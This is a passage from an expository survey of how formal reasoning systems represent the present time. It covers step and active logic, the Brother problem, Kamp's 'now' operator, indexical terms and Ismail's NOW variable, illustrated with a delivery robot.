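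In step logic, the agent has no beliefs at step 0. At each later step it receives a finite set of observations, which may be empty, and draws every conclusion its rules allow from the previous step's beliefs. If it has the three beliefs above at step 5, it will believe $B$ at step 6 and $C$ at step 7.

The most developed version in the 1990 paper, $SL_7$, has three special predicates:

- $\text{Now}(i)$ means that the current step is $i$.
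- $K(i,\alpha)$ means that the agent believes the formula $\alpha$ at step $i$. The letter stands for "know", but the logic does not distinguish knowledge from belief.
- $\text{Contra}(i,\alpha,\beta)$ means that the agent believes both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at step $i$ and that one is the negation of the other.

Some of the formulas are hard to read in the 1990 paper, but Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues, in *Active Logics*, a later report, give the same seven rules with names:

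| Rule | What has to hold | What the agent believes at step $i+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clock | Nothing | $\text{Now}(i+1)$ |
| 2. Observation | The agent observes $\alpha$ at step $i+1$ | $\alpha$ |
| 3. Modus ponens | It believes $\alpha$ and $\alpha\to\beta$ at step $i$ | $\beta$ |
| 4. Extended modus ponens | At step $i$ it believes $P_1(a),\ldots,P_n(a)$ and $\forall x[(P_1(x)\wedge\ldots\wedge P_n(x))\to Q(x)]$ | $Q(a)$ |
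| 5. Negative introspection | At step $i$ it does not believe $\alpha$, but $\alpha$ is part of something it believes | $\neg K(i,\alpha)$ |
| 6. Contradiction | It believes $\alpha$ and $\neg\alpha$ at step $i$ | $\text{Contra}(i,\alpha,\neg\alpha)$ |
| 7. Inheritance | It believes $\alpha$ at step $i$, with the two exceptions below | $\alpha$ |

The agent keeps a belief from one step to the next by inheriting it, with two exceptions. It never inherits a belief of the form $\text{Now}(j)$, and it does not inherit $\alpha$ if it has just noted, by Rule 6, that $\alpha$ contradicted another of its beliefs at the previous step.

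Suppose that at step 5 the delivery robot believes "the lift is out of service" and "if the lift is out of service, take the stairs". At step 6 it keeps both beliefs and adds "take the stairs", but it replaces $\text{Now}(5)$ with $\text{Now}(6)$. It has given up a belief that was certain and correct, without any evidence against it. A robot that updates by conditioning cannot give up a certain belief, so it stays certain that it is noon.

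Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis describe Rule 1 as looking at a clock that ticks while the agent reasons. This clock always shows $i$ at step $i$, so the agent never has to deal with a missed tick. If the clock only counts steps, a robot that somebody switches off after step 500 and restarts the next morning will correctly believe $\text{Now}(501)$, but it can't tell from this that a night has passed. Ismail also criticises the use of integers for time steps.

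$SL_7$ attaches step numbers only to clock readings, introspections and contradictions. The introspection $\neg K(5,B)$ needs a number because an agent that fails to know $B$ at step 5 and learns it at step 8 should still be able to remember that it did not know $B$ at step 5. If $B$ itself had a number, the agent would need more complicated rules to keep believing it at later steps.

Each agent also has a meta-theory, which describes its beliefs from outside. For the simplest agent, which derives only tautologies and has no $\text{Now}$, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis report a proof that the meta-theory is complete, meaning that for every step $i$ and formula $\alpha$, it implies either $K(i,\alpha)$ or $\neg K(i,\alpha)$. Like the robot's timetable, this meta-theory covers every step without marking one as the present.

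### Why self-knowledge arrives one step late

To find out at step 5 whether it believes $B$ at step 5, the agent has to look through its beliefs, which it can do only once it has them all. If it finds that $B$ is missing and adds $\neg K(5,B)$ to those beliefs, it changes the set it has just looked through.

Step logic allows the agent only finitely many beliefs at each step, because the agent is supposed to reason in real time. An oracle therefore could not add every correct statement of ignorance to the agent's beliefs at once. There are infinitely many formulas that the agent does not believe at step 5, so it would need infinitely many beliefs to cover them all.

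Rule 5 avoids both problems by delaying the answer. The agent looks through its step-5 beliefs and concludes $\neg K(5,B)$ at step 6. The introspection lag is this delay between being in a state and believing that one is in it. The agent can therefore know that it lacked a belief one step ago, but not that it lacks it now.

The rule also applies only to formulas that already occur within the agent's beliefs. An agent that believes "if $P$ then $B$" can notice that it does not believe $B$, but an agent that has never come across $B$ cannot. As Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis put it, "You can't know you don't know something, if you never heard of it." This restriction keeps the number of new beliefs finite.

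The lag changes how the agent can reason from ignorance. One might want to give it the rule "if I don't know $B$ now, then $B$ is false", or

$$\forall x\,[(\text{Now}(x)\wedge\neg K(x,B))\to\neg B].$$

The agent could never use this rule as intended, because by the time it believes $\neg K(5,B)$ it also believes $\text{Now}(6)$. The rule has to refer to the previous step:

$$\forall x\,[(\text{Now}(x)\wedge\neg K(x-1,B))\to\neg B].$$

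Using the revised rule takes another step, so the agent doesn't conclude $\neg B$ until step 7. It does so because it did not know $B$ at step 5, even though it may have learned $B$ in between.

### The Brother problem

The computer scientist Robert Moore's Brother problem is a standard example of reasoning from ignorance. Someone with no information about a brother reasons that they would know if they had one, and concludes that they don't. Let $B$ stand for "I have a brother" and $P$ for something that implies it, such as "my parents have two sons". The agent observes $P\to B$ and the revised rule at step 5. The table below lists its new beliefs at each step, omitting those it inherits.

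| Step | New beliefs |
|---|---|
| 5 | $\text{Now}(5)$, $P\to B$ and the revised rule |
| 6 | $\text{Now}(6)$, $\neg K(5,P)$, $\neg K(5,B)$, $\neg K(5,\neg B)$ |
| 7 | $\text{Now}(7)$, $\neg B$, $\neg K(6,P)$, $\neg K(6,B)$, $\neg K(6,\neg B)$ |

At step 6 the agent finds that it did not believe $B$ at step 5, written $\neg K(5,B)$. Together with $\text{Now}(6)$, this satisfies the rule for $x=6$, so the agent concludes $\neg B$ at step 7. If it had observed $B$ at step 5, Rule 5 would not have produced $\neg K(5,B)$, and the agent would not have concluded $\neg B$.

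In the harder version, the agent also observes $P$ at step 5. It now has enough information to work out that it has a brother, but has not yet done so.

| Step | New beliefs | Does it believe it has a brother? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $\text{Now}(5)$, $P$, $P\to B$ and the revised rule | No opinion |
| 6 | $\text{Now}(6)$, $B$, $\neg K(5,B)$, $\neg K(5,\neg B)$ | Yes |
| 7 | $\text{Now}(7)$, $\neg B$, $\neg K(6,\neg B)$ | Both yes and no |
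| 8 | $\text{Now}(8)$, $\text{Contra}(7,B,\neg B)$ | Both yes and no |
| 9 | $\text{Now}(9)$, $\text{Contra}(8,B,\neg B)$, and $B$ again | Yes |

At step 6 the agent concludes $B$ from $P$ and $P\to B$. It also correctly concludes that it did not believe $B$ at step 5. It then applies the rule and concludes $\neg B$ at step 7, which contradicts $B$. In a classical logic, every statement would follow from this contradiction. Here the agent takes one step to notice it and one more to stop inheriting both $B$ and $\neg B$.

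The agent recovers $B$ because it still believes $P$ and $P\to B$, so modus ponens produces $B$ again at step 9. It doesn't derive $\neg B$ at step 9, because that would require believing $\neg K(7,B)$ at step 8, and it did believe $B$ at step 7. The agent still believes $\neg K(5,B)$, which is still true, but step 5 is no longer the previous step.

The agent ends up with the right belief here because one of the two arguments depends on the time. If the agent believed $P$, $P\to B$, "I am an only child" and "if I am an only child, I have no brother", it would derive both $B$ and $\neg B$ again at every step. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis recognize that blocking inheritance is not enough in such cases and that the agent would have to look for the beliefs that led to the contradiction.

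### The dangling time parameter

The success of the harder version also depends on how the revised rule is written. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis compare it with another version, which is equivalent in classical logic:

| | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $\forall x[(\text{Now}(x)\wedge\neg K(x-1,B))\to\neg B]$ | $\forall x[\text{Now}(x)\to(\neg K(x-1,B)\to\neg B)]$ |
| How the agent uses it | It needs both conditions at the same step | It can use $\text{Now}(x)$ first and the other condition at any later step |
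| What it derives from $\text{Now}(6)$ alone | Nothing | $\neg K(5,B)\to\neg B$, at step 7 |
| What happens when it also observes $P$ | It gives up $\neg B$ by step 9 | It derives $\neg B$ at step 8 and again at every later step |

With Axiom 2, the agent uses $\text{Now}(6)$ to derive "if I did not know $B$ at step 5, then $B$ is false". This conditional was meant to apply only when step 5 was the previous step. But it no longer contains $\text{Now}$, so the agent inherits it at every later step. The agent also keeps the true belief that it did not know $B$ at step 5. From these two beliefs it keeps deriving $\neg B$, even after it has learned about its brother. The 5 in the formula is a dangling time parameter, a number that is no longer connected to the present.

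Something similar could happen to the delivery robot if its instructions included "if it is now 14:00, then if the corridor looks empty, enter it". At 14:00 it would derive "if the corridor looks empty, enter it" and could still be following that instruction at 16:00. Dropping $\text{Now}(14{:}00)$ a minute later would not help, because the robot would already have used it to derive the instruction.

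Rule 7 has a related gap. It blocks a belief only if the belief is exactly $\text{Now}(j)$, so an agent that believed "it is step 5 and the lift is working" would inherit the whole sentence. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis say a stronger restriction would be desirable in general, but it is not obvious what it should be.

They consider replacing the axiom with a special inference rule that goes from $\text{Now}(i)$ and $\neg K(i-1,B)$ to $\neg B$. This is safer because it leaves no intermediate formula to inherit. But an inference rule is not one of the agent's beliefs, so the agent cannot reason about it as it can about an axiom it believes. They therefore prefer Axiom 1, although they acknowledge that a solution should not depend on which of two equivalent formulas is used.

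### When the agent stays consistent

A step logic is step-wise consistent if the agent's beliefs at each step are consistent with one another. Beliefs from different steps may still conflict. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis prove that $SL_7$ with the seven rules is step-wise consistent if its observations meet two conditions:

- Every observation is logically valid, meaning that it is true under every interpretation, as "it is raining or it is not raining" is.
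- No observation contains the predicate $\text{Now}$.

The proof constructs an interpretation $M_i$ for each step $i$. In $M_i$, $\text{Now}(i)$ is true and every other $\text{Now}(j)$ is false. $K(j,\alpha)$ is true exactly when the agent believes $\alpha$ at step $j$, and all other predicates are false of everything. The proof then shows by induction on $i$ that everything the agent believes at step $i$ is true in $M_i$, so those beliefs cannot contradict one another.

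To see why the second condition matters, suppose the agent observes the tautology $\text{Now}(5)\to\text{Now}(5)$ by step 5. At step 5 it also believes $\text{Now}(5)$, so at step 6 it derives $\text{Now}(5)$ again by modus ponens, alongside $\text{Now}(6)$. The ban on inheriting $\text{Now}(5)$ doesn't prevent this, because the agent derives it again at every later step.

These conditions exclude nearly everything a useful agent would need to know. The theorem doesn't cover the Brother problem, for example, because $P\to B$ is not a logical truth and Axiom 1 contains $\text{Now}$. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis deal with its three cases separately. The agent's beliefs are consistent at every step if it observes neither $P$ nor $B$, or if it observes $B$ directly. If it observes $P$, they are consistent again from step 9.

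It would be more useful for a logic to be self-stabilizing, meaning that an agent that receives only finitely many observations, however contradictory, eventually becomes consistent and stays so. The example of the only child whose parents have two sons shows that the seven rules do not guarantee this. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis conjecture that there is "a powerful and natural class" of self-stabilizing step logics. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues later mention a theorem about recovering from contradictions. The theorem assumes that the agent receives no new observations after some step.

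Resolving a contradiction is not always worth the time it takes. In one of the field's standard examples, Dudley has to save Nell from an approaching train, and he may do better to set a contradiction aside than to investigate it.

### One agent in a static world

The interpretations in the consistency proof describe the agent's record of its own beliefs, and they exist only if those beliefs are consistent. Defining which inferences are correct for an agent with contradictory beliefs requires a different semantics. *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world* (Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, 2008) provides one under strong simplifying assumptions. There is one agent, nothing changes except its beliefs, and its language is essentially propositional, with no variables or quantifiers.

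Their starting point is that contradictory beliefs can seem consistent to somebody who has not noticed the contradiction. For example, Fred believes that John is happy ($H$), that John is from the Midwest ($M$), and that if John is from the Midwest, he is unhappy ($M\to\neg H$). Classical logic has no interpretation in which all three are true. But if Fred hasn't put them together, the $H$ in the first belief and the $H$ in the third may as well be different sentences. An apperception function represents this by attaching numbers to the symbols:

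$$\{H,\;M,\;M\to\neg H\}\ \longmapsto\ \{H^1,\;M^2,\;M^2\to\neg H^2\}.$$

The result is consistent because $H^1$ and $H^2$ count as different sentences. For any set of beliefs about the world, some apperception function makes the set consistent, since a function can give every occurrence of a symbol its own number.

Anderson and colleagues use this to define what follows from the agent's beliefs in one step. A set of conclusions about the world follows if a single apperception function makes the beliefs consistent and the conclusions follow classically from the beliefs that remain after we remove any directly contradictory pairs. In Fred's case, $H^1$ and $\neg H^2$ follow. At the next step we ignore the numbers when looking for direct contradictions, so Fred can conclude that he believed both $H$ and $\neg H$.

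Beliefs about the agent itself work differently. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of its beliefs at time $t$. The interpretation for the next moment, $H^{\Sigma}_{t+1}$, makes $\text{Now}(s)$ true under the following condition:

$$H^{\Sigma}_{t+1}\models\text{Now}(s)\iff s=t+1\ \text{ and }\ \text{Now}(t)\in\Sigma.$$

$\text{Now}(t+1)$ follows from $\text{Now}(t)$ in one step, and $\text{Now}(t+5)$ follows in five steps but not in one. It is also correct to infer $\neg\text{Now}(t)$ from $\text{Now}(t)$, because the premise and the conclusion belong to different times. In classical logic, a consistent sentence never entails its own negation.

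In this version the agent infers the new time from its previous belief about the time, whereas in Rule 1 of the 1990 paper it looks at a clock. If an agent relied on this inference alone and began with the wrong time, it would stay wrong by the same amount.

Anderson and colleagues prove that six rules are sound under their definition. These include the clock rule, inheritance, a restricted form of modus ponens, and introspection about what the agent believes and does not believe. They also prove that a contradiction does not imply every statement. If the agent's beliefs about the world are consistent and nobody has attached numbers to the symbols, exactly the same conclusions about the world follow as in classical logic.

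An earlier version of the semantics removed the numbers after every step. Johan Hovold, then a student at Lund University, found that this brought the swamping problem back. Suppose an agent believes $A$, $A\to B$ and $\neg B$, and let $C$ be any sentence at all:

1. Attach a number to the $A$ that stands alone, so that the three beliefs are consistent. From $\neg B$ the agent can infer $B\to C$, because a conditional with a false first part is true in classical logic.
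2. Remove the number, then attach one to the $B$ in $\neg B$ instead. From $A$, $A\to B$ and $B\to C$, the agent can now infer $C$.

The 2008 version prevents this by keeping the numbers, but symbols with different numbers no longer match, so the agent can draw fewer conclusions. One could also remove the numbers again and drop the rule that derives $B\to C$ from $\neg B$. Anderson and colleagues leave open which combination of rules would let a practical agent infer the most without making mistakes.

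The static world is a severe restriction for an embedded agent, because it means that the delivery robot's lift could never break down. Anderson and colleagues expect that adding dated facts would be straightforward, but that deciding which beliefs the agent should inherit as time passes would not be. If it is raining at $t$, the agent can believe for ever that it was raining at $t$. The agent can reasonably assume that the rain is continuing five minutes later, but not a day later. It can assume for a very long time that a mountain has not moved.

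The semantics also cannot represent the Brother problem's rule as either Axiom 1 or Axiom 2, because sentences about the agent and sentences about the world belong to separate parts of the language, and only the part about the world has a symbol for "if". The problem of the dangling time parameter therefore does not arise, but the semantics doesn't solve it either.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In ordinary predicate logic, a predicate applies to a thing, such as a bird or a number, and not to a sentence, so $K(5,B)$ needs a quoted name for the sentence $B$. The 1990 paper acknowledges this but omits the quotation marks. In *Quotation for Real-Time Metacognition*, Goldberg, Josyula and Perlis argue that an agent needs them to reason about how its own beliefs change. For example, an agent that records $\text{heard}(\text{“sound(alarm)”})$ can consider whether to trust the report without yet believing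 that an alarm is sounding. A robot can also use quotation to update the record of its own actions, replacing "do: move left" with "doing: move left" when its wheels start and with "done" when they stop. The formal system and the software had yet to be built when the paper was written.

Goldberg (2022), in *Time-Situated Metacognitive Agency and Other Aspects of Commonsense Reasoning*, then designed the system and implemented it in a new automated reasoner. Goldberg and Perlis, in *Real-Time Metacognition and Applications*, explain why quotation marks alone are not enough. A rule for birds might be

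$$\text{bird}(x)\wedge\neg\text{know}(\text{“}\neg\text{flies}(x)\text{”})\to\text{flies}(x).$$

The $x$ inside the quotation marks is part of the quoted sentence and has no connection with the $x$ outside. The agent therefore can't use the rule to check whether it believes that a particular bird, Tweety, does not fly. The new software has a special mark that gives a variable inside the quotation the value it has outside. When $x$ is Tweety, the agent looks for the sentence "Tweety does not fly" among its current beliefs.

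Many other logics for such rules require the agent to check that "Tweety flies" is consistent with everything it believes, which no algorithm can do in general. Here the agent only has to look through a finite list. This is much faster, but the agent may jump to a conclusion and change its mind after thinking a little longer.

In one of Goldberg and Perlis's examples, the agent, Alma, believes that all mollusks have shells, that cephalopods are mollusks and that cephalopods have no shells. It then learns that Steve is a cephalopod. By step 3 it believes both that Steve has a shell and that he does not. It notices the contradiction, weakens its rule to "mollusks typically have shells", and decides that Steve is an abnormal mollusk. At every step, it also has to answer the question "Do I believe that Steve has a shell?" For step 5 it answers both yes and no. By step 8 it has settled on Steve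 having no shell, but it answers no for step 8 only at step 9, so its introspection still lags by one step.

Alma can also reason about what other agents believe. It keeps a separate set of beliefs for each one and applies its own inference rules to that set. In a scenario from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, Alma tells Bob about a cake for Carol's birthday while Carol is close enough to hear. Alma concludes at step 8 that the cake will not surprise Carol, at step 12 that Carol believes this too, and at step 14 that Bob believes that Carol believes it.

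*Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* applies the earlier formalism to a puzzle in which timing also matters. In the usual version, each man has a white spot on his forehead and can see the others' spots but not his own. One of them infers from the others' silence that his own spot is white. Their silence is evidence only if they have had enough time to work out the answer, so he needs to know how much time has passed.

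### Limits of the implementations

Programmers have been running active logics for decades. Purang (2001), in *Alma/Carne*, described a general-purpose implementation and a reasoner built on it that handled many standard examples of rules with exceptions. Herron and Josyula (2023), in *An Analysis of the Deliberation and Task Performance*, gave an active-logic agent limited time to search for a target and compared six sets of axioms for choosing its actions. They found that balancing boldness and caution was important.

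The agent's beliefs about its own past accumulate, which creates a practical difficulty. In the simple version of the Brother problem, it adds $\neg K(i,P)$ and $\neg K(i,B)$ at every step. The University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* puts the length of a step at perhaps 0.1 seconds. At that speed, the agent would gain 72,000 such beliefs an hour and have more to search each time it introspected. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues describe the memory model from which step logic developed, which kept only a few formulas in its short-term memory. Eight was the smallest number that worked well across several kinds of task, and larger numbers did not help. By 2008 the implementations were moving beliefs older than a certain age to a searchable log, and Anderson and colleagues were still looking for a more intelligent way to forget.

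The software, Alma, also goes beyond the 2008 semantics. It has rules with variables and reasons about several agents, while the soundness proofs apply to one agent with a propositional language. Goldberg and Perlis leave some problems with exceptions to future work. Alma can handle nested categories, such as cephalopods within mollusks, but the method doesn't extend to categories that only partly overlap.

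In all of these systems, a step is the shortest unit of time, so the agent cannot notice anything about a thought while having it. In *Diasynchronic Logic*, Brody and Perlis sketch a logic in which a single sentence unfolds over time while the agent is aware of it, so that a thought can change before it is complete.

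## Other ways to represent “now” in a reasoning system

Active logic stores the present time as a belief, $\text{Now}(i)$, and replaces that belief at every step. Other systems represent "now" with an operator, with a term, or with a variable outside the agent's beliefs. These approaches are easiest to compare on a single task. Suppose someone tells the delivery robot at 13:50 to "cross the road if the walk light is on now". The robot reaches the kerb at 14:00. It also remembers that the light was on at 13:40, when the robot last crossed. It should cross only if the light is on at 14:00, regardless of whether the light was on at 13:40 or 13:50.

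### Tense logic and Kamp's operator

Arthur Prior, who wrote about "Thank goodness that's over", also developed tense logic, in which "it was the case that" ($P$) and "it will be the case that" ($F$) are operators, like "not". If $t\models p$ means that $p$ is true at time $t$, then

$$t\models Pp \iff t'\models p \text{ for some } t' \text{ earlier than } t,$$

$$t\models Fp \iff t'\models p \text{ for some } t' \text{ later than } t.$$

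A sentence with neither tense operator is about the time at which we evaluate it, so the logic needs no separate symbol for the present. At 14:00, the robot's memory of its last crossing is $PL$ ("the light was on"), which does not imply $L$ ("the light is on").

Each operator moves the time of evaluation, and neither can return it to the present. Hans Kamp pointed out in 1971 that the English word "now" does exactly this. "I learned last week that there would be an earthquake" leaves the date of the earthquake open, but "I learned last week that there would now be an earthquake" puts it at the moment of speaking. To capture the difference, Kamp evaluated sentences at two times, the time of utterance $u$ and the time $t$ that the other operators have reached, and added an operator $N$:

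$$u,t\models Np \iff u,u\models p.$$

Blackburn and Jørgensen, in *Indexical Hybrid Tense Logic*, also use "now" as a name for the time of utterance. They distinguish formulas that are true at every time from formulas that are true whenever somebody utters them. The formula "now", like the sentence "I am here now", is true whenever somebody utters it but not at every time. Their logic also has symbols for yesterday, today and tomorrow, and it correctly makes "Niels will die yesterday" false in every context. Stojnić and Altshuler (2021), in *Formal properties of now revisited*, point out that the English word "now" can also refer to a time that a story has reached, and that it can occur with the past tense.

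Kamp's operator doesn't help the robot. Kamp proved that, at the time of utterance, every formula of this logic that contains $N$ is equivalent to one without it. Blackburn and Jørgensen explain this with an argument by Balder ten Cate. Within a formula $\varphi$, a part $N\psi$ has the same truth value wherever the other operators take us, so we can replace it with "true" ($\top$) or "false" ($\bot$):

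$$\varphi\ \leftrightarrow\ (N\psi\wedge\varphi[\top])\ \vee\ (\neg N\psi\wedge\varphi[\bot]).$$

Repeating this step brings every $N$ outside the other operators. There, at the time of utterance, $N\psi$ simply means $\psi$.

The robot needs a way to update its stored sentences as time passes. If it stores $L$ at 13:40, it has to replace $L$ with $PL$ soon afterwards. It could store its instruction at 13:50 as $G(L\to C)$, where $G$ means "it will always be the case that" and $C$ means that the robot crosses. But to derive $L\to C$ from this at 14:00, it has to register that time has passed since 13:50, and tense logic has no rule for doing so. Ismail (2001), in *Reasoning and Acting in Time*, describes the present in tense logic as a static point from which one views other events.

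### An indexical term for the time of acting

Lespérance and Levesque (1990), in *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans*, give a robot two indexical terms, $self$ and $now$. They evaluate each formula at a world, an agent and a time, $(w,a,t)$, much like a centred world, so $self$ refers to $a$ and $now$ refers to $t$. Their example is a robot on a grid that can move forward one square, turn, sense whether its square has an object on it, and pick objects up. They prove that the robot may be unable to pick up an object at position $p$ even if it is standing at $p$ and knows that the object is at $p$, because it may not know its own position. But if it knows that there is an object here and that it isn't holding anything, it can pick something up without knowing where "here" is.

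The same holds for times. If the robot knows that the light is on now, it doesn't need the clock time. Ismail writes the instruction in the notation of Lespérance and Levesque (1994), in *An Argument for Indexical Representations in Temporal Reasoning*:

$$\text{if}(\text{At}(now,\text{WalkLightOn}),\ \text{Cross},\ \text{noOp}),$$

where $\text{noOp}$ means doing nothing. The term $now$ gets its value when the robot executes the plan. It therefore refers to 14:00, even though the robot stored the plan at 13:50.

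This flexibility is useful in a plan but harmful in a record. If the robot stored "it is raining" as $\text{At}(now,\text{Raining})$, the sentence would be about a different time each minute, so the robot would in effect believe that it is always raining. Ismail quotes a remedy from Lespérance and Levesque (1995), in *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action*. The robot replaces "now" in its records with a new constant and adds an equation between that constant and $now$, so that "only this single assertion need be updated as time passes":

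| Time | Record | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | $\text{At}(c_1,\text{Raining})$ | $now=c_1$ |
| 13:51 | $\text{At}(c_1,\text{Raining})$ and $c_1<c_2$ | $now=c_2$ |

Ismail objects that this works only if the robot limits its ordinary reasoning about equality. At 13:50 the robot could use the equation to derive $\text{At}(now,\text{Raining})$, and if it kept this conclusion, it would again believe that it is always raining. Active logic's dangling time parameter is a similar error in reverse, where the agent keeps an old number that is no longer connected to the present. The robot could mark every conclusion that depends on the equation and delete them all together, but then it would lose part of the saving.

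### The unmentionable now

*Two Problems with Reasoning and Acting in Time* (Ismail and Shapiro, 2000) removes "now" from the language of its agent, Cassie. Instead, a variable outside the logic, called NOW, points to the term for the current time, such as $t_1$, and moves to a new term whenever Cassie acts. The expression $*\text{NOW}$ is shorthand for the term NOW points to. Cassie keeps its beliefs about earlier times so that it can report what happened. It ran on a mobile robot that found and followed people on request, and in a simulation where it cleared unexploded bombs.

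In this design it is hard to state a rule about what to do at some future present. Suppose Cassie works in a factory and should leave when the fire alarm sounds:

$$\forall t\ \ \text{When Holds}(\text{Sounds(alarm)},t)\ \text{do Leave(building)}.$$

If somebody tells Cassie that the alarm sounded yesterday, this rule applies and Cassie leaves the building. A similar rule would send the delivery robot into the road because the light was on at 13:40. Replacing $t$ with $*\text{NOW}$ doesn't help, because if NOW points to $t_1$ when Cassie receives the rule, the rule will apply only to an alarm at $t_1$. Ismail and Shapiro call this the problem of the unmentionable now.

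They consider two repairs and reject both:

- **A predicate for the current time.** The rule could require both that the alarm sounds at $t$ and that $t$ is the current time. But which time is current keeps changing, so Cassie would have to record it with a date, as "at $t$, the current time is $t$". This is true of every past time too, so yesterday's alarm would still satisfy the rule. Deleting the old records would conflict with Cassie's need to remember.
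- **A time stamp on each belief.** Cassie could act only if it acquired the belief at the same time as the condition held. This deals with the report about yesterday's alarm. But when the delivery robot checks at 14:00 whether the light is on, it can still find the record from 13:40, in which both times are 13:40.

Their solution leaves time out of the rule, which becomes "When Sounds(alarm) do Leave(building)", and has the reasoning procedures insert $*\text{NOW}$ whenever Cassie uses the rule. When Cassie learns that a state holds at $*\text{NOW}$, the procedure drops the time and looks for rules about that state. When a plan depends on a state, the procedure searches for a belief that the state holds at $*\text{NOW}$. At the kerb, the robot therefore searches for $\text{Holds}(\text{On(walk-light)},*\text{NOW})$, and its memory of 13:40 doesn't match.

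In the dissertation, Ismail extends this to rules with several conditions, such as "when the alarm is sounding and you are in the building, leave". The agent first combines the two present states into one so that it can drop the time from both. Ismail concedes that an indexical term could state the original rule directly, by requiring that the alarm sounds at $t$ and that $t=now$, but the aim is to see how far one can go without such a term.

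### The fleeting now

Inserting the current time isn't enough if the time changes before the robot has its answer. Suppose that at $t_1$ the robot searches for a belief that the light is on at $t_1$. It finds none, so it turns its camera to look. Turning the camera is an action, so NOW moves on to $t_2$. The robot sees that the light is on at $t_2$, but it was searching for a belief about $t_1$, so the search fails and the robot stays on the kerb. Ismail and Shapiro call this the problem of the fleeting now.

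They suggest that the robot is using too short a present. As they point out, the word "now" can cover an hour at a desk, a habit of daily exercise or the years that a doctorate takes. They therefore replace the single value of NOW with a stack of nested intervals, the shortest on top:

1. The top interval is $t_1$, the present in which the robot is trying to follow its instruction.
2. Before it turns the camera, the robot adds a shorter interval, $t_2$, to the top of the stack.
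3. When the camera turns, $t_3$ replaces $t_2$.
4. The robot sees that the light is on, and records that it is on over some interval $t_4$ that includes $t_3$.
5. It removes $t_3$, so $t_1$ is the present again.
6. It assumes that $t_4$ also includes $t_1$, concludes that the light is on at $t_1$, and crosses.

The last step is a guess, because the robot saw the light only during $t_3$. Ismail and Shapiro compare it to the frame problem, the problem of working out what stays the same when something happens. The guess is reasonable if the camera takes one second to turn and the light stays on for twenty, but not if the camera takes fifteen seconds. Ismail and Shapiro call their solution a sketch and leave open exactly when an agent should add or remove an interval. A designer could sometimes avoid the problem by writing the plan as "look at the light, and then cross if it is on", so that the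 robot doesn't have to look in the middle of the test.

### Ismail's four criteria

In *Now*, Ismail distinguishes two uses of the word "now". Someone who looks out of a window and says "It is now raining" uses the word as a tense marker, to say that the rain is falling as they speak. In a note on a door that reads "I am not in now", the word refers to the time when somebody reads the note. The robot needs the first use for what it sees at the kerb and the second for its instruction.

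According to Ismail, an adequate treatment should account for both uses and for the passage of time. It should also need little computation to keep up with the time and avoid assumptions about time or the agent that have no other motivation.

| Approach | Both uses of "now" | Passage of time | Little computation | No unmotivated assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense logic | Tense marker only | No | Not at issue | Not at issue |
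| Indexical term with one equation | Yes | Yes | Weak, because it needs special rules for equality | Weak, for the same reason and because the agent erases beliefs |
| Active logic | Tense marker, but no explicit treatment of notes | Yes | Yes | Weak, because times are integers |
| Ismail's layered agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ismail objects to integers because they leave no room to add a moment between two consecutive past steps. Suppose a door opens at step 5 and closes at step 6, and at step 20 somebody tells the robot that a cat got in between. There is no integer between 5 and 6, so the robot cannot date the cat's arrival. If its times were names such as $t_5$ and $t_6$, with separate statements about their order, it could add a new name between them. This is a drawback for a robot that takes reports from people, but it seems easy to repair by keeping integers for the steps of reasoning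 and allowing dates such as 5.5 for events in the world.

The verdict that active logic has no explicit treatment of notes also seems too strict. The revised rule in the Brother problem applies at whichever step is current, which is how a note works. The same form would do for the road:

$$\forall x\,[(\text{Now}(x)\wedge\text{On}(\text{light},x))\to\text{Cross}].$$

Ismail and Shapiro's argument against a predicate for the current time doesn't rule this out, because an active-logic agent drops $\text{Now}(5)$ at step 6. Ismail objects to the single equation, arguing that no natural kind of forgetting would remove exactly the beliefs about "now" at every tick of the clock. But that objection would apply equally to $\text{Now}(5)$, and Ismail doesn't count it against active logic.

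### A language of thought without "now"

Ismail proposes an agent with three layers, developed from Cassie's design. The top layer, the knowledge layer, contains sentences in ordinary first-order logic, such as "the light is on at $t_3$", and has no indexicals. The middle layer, the perceptuo-motor layer, contains the routines for simple actions, the links between symbols and perceived objects, a list of scheduled actions, and the variable NOW. The lowest layer controls the sensors and motors. NOW belongs in the middle layer because, for Ismail, noticing that time has passed is more like perceiving than reasoning.

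Directives link the agent's beliefs to its actions. $\text{Whenever}(s,a)$ makes the agent do $a$ each time it believes that $s$ holds at $*\text{NOW}$, and $\text{When}(s,a)$ does so only once. The instruction about the road is the conditional action $\text{If}(\text{On(walk-light)},\text{Cross},\text{NoOp})$. The agent schedules the crossing if its beliefs include $\text{Holds}(\text{On(walk-light)},*\text{NOW})$, and otherwise schedules doing nothing. When it performs a simple action with NOW at $t_1$, it introduces two new times in the order $t_1\prec t_2\prec t_3$, records that it acted at $t_2$, and moves NOW to $t_3$. The passage of time never requires it to delete a belief.

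Ismail applies the rules to Perry's shopper, who has the standing directive to fix the mess whenever he is making one:

| NOW | Clock | What the agent comes to believe | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | 12:00 | Nothing about a mess | None |
| $t_2$ | 12:01 | The author of "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" is making a mess at $t_2$ | None |
| $t_3$ | 12:02 | I am that author, and I am making a mess at $t_3$ | Fixes the mess |

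The agent's "I" is an ordinary constant here. The clock readings don't affect what the agent does, though they would if it had a directive to act at 12:05.

Ismail proves that the agent carries out an action when a directive calls for it, assuming that simple actions take no time and always succeed. But the rules also require the agent to draw every conclusion that follows from its beliefs before it acts. First-order logic allows infinitely many conclusions, so an agent following the rules literally would never act. NOW moves only when the agent acts, so its reasoning takes no time. Ismail mentions that NOW could move at every inference instead, as in active logic, and thinks that little depends on the choice. However, the problem of the fleeting now would then return, because a belief that the light is on at $*\text{NOW}$ could be about a past moment by the time the agent used it.

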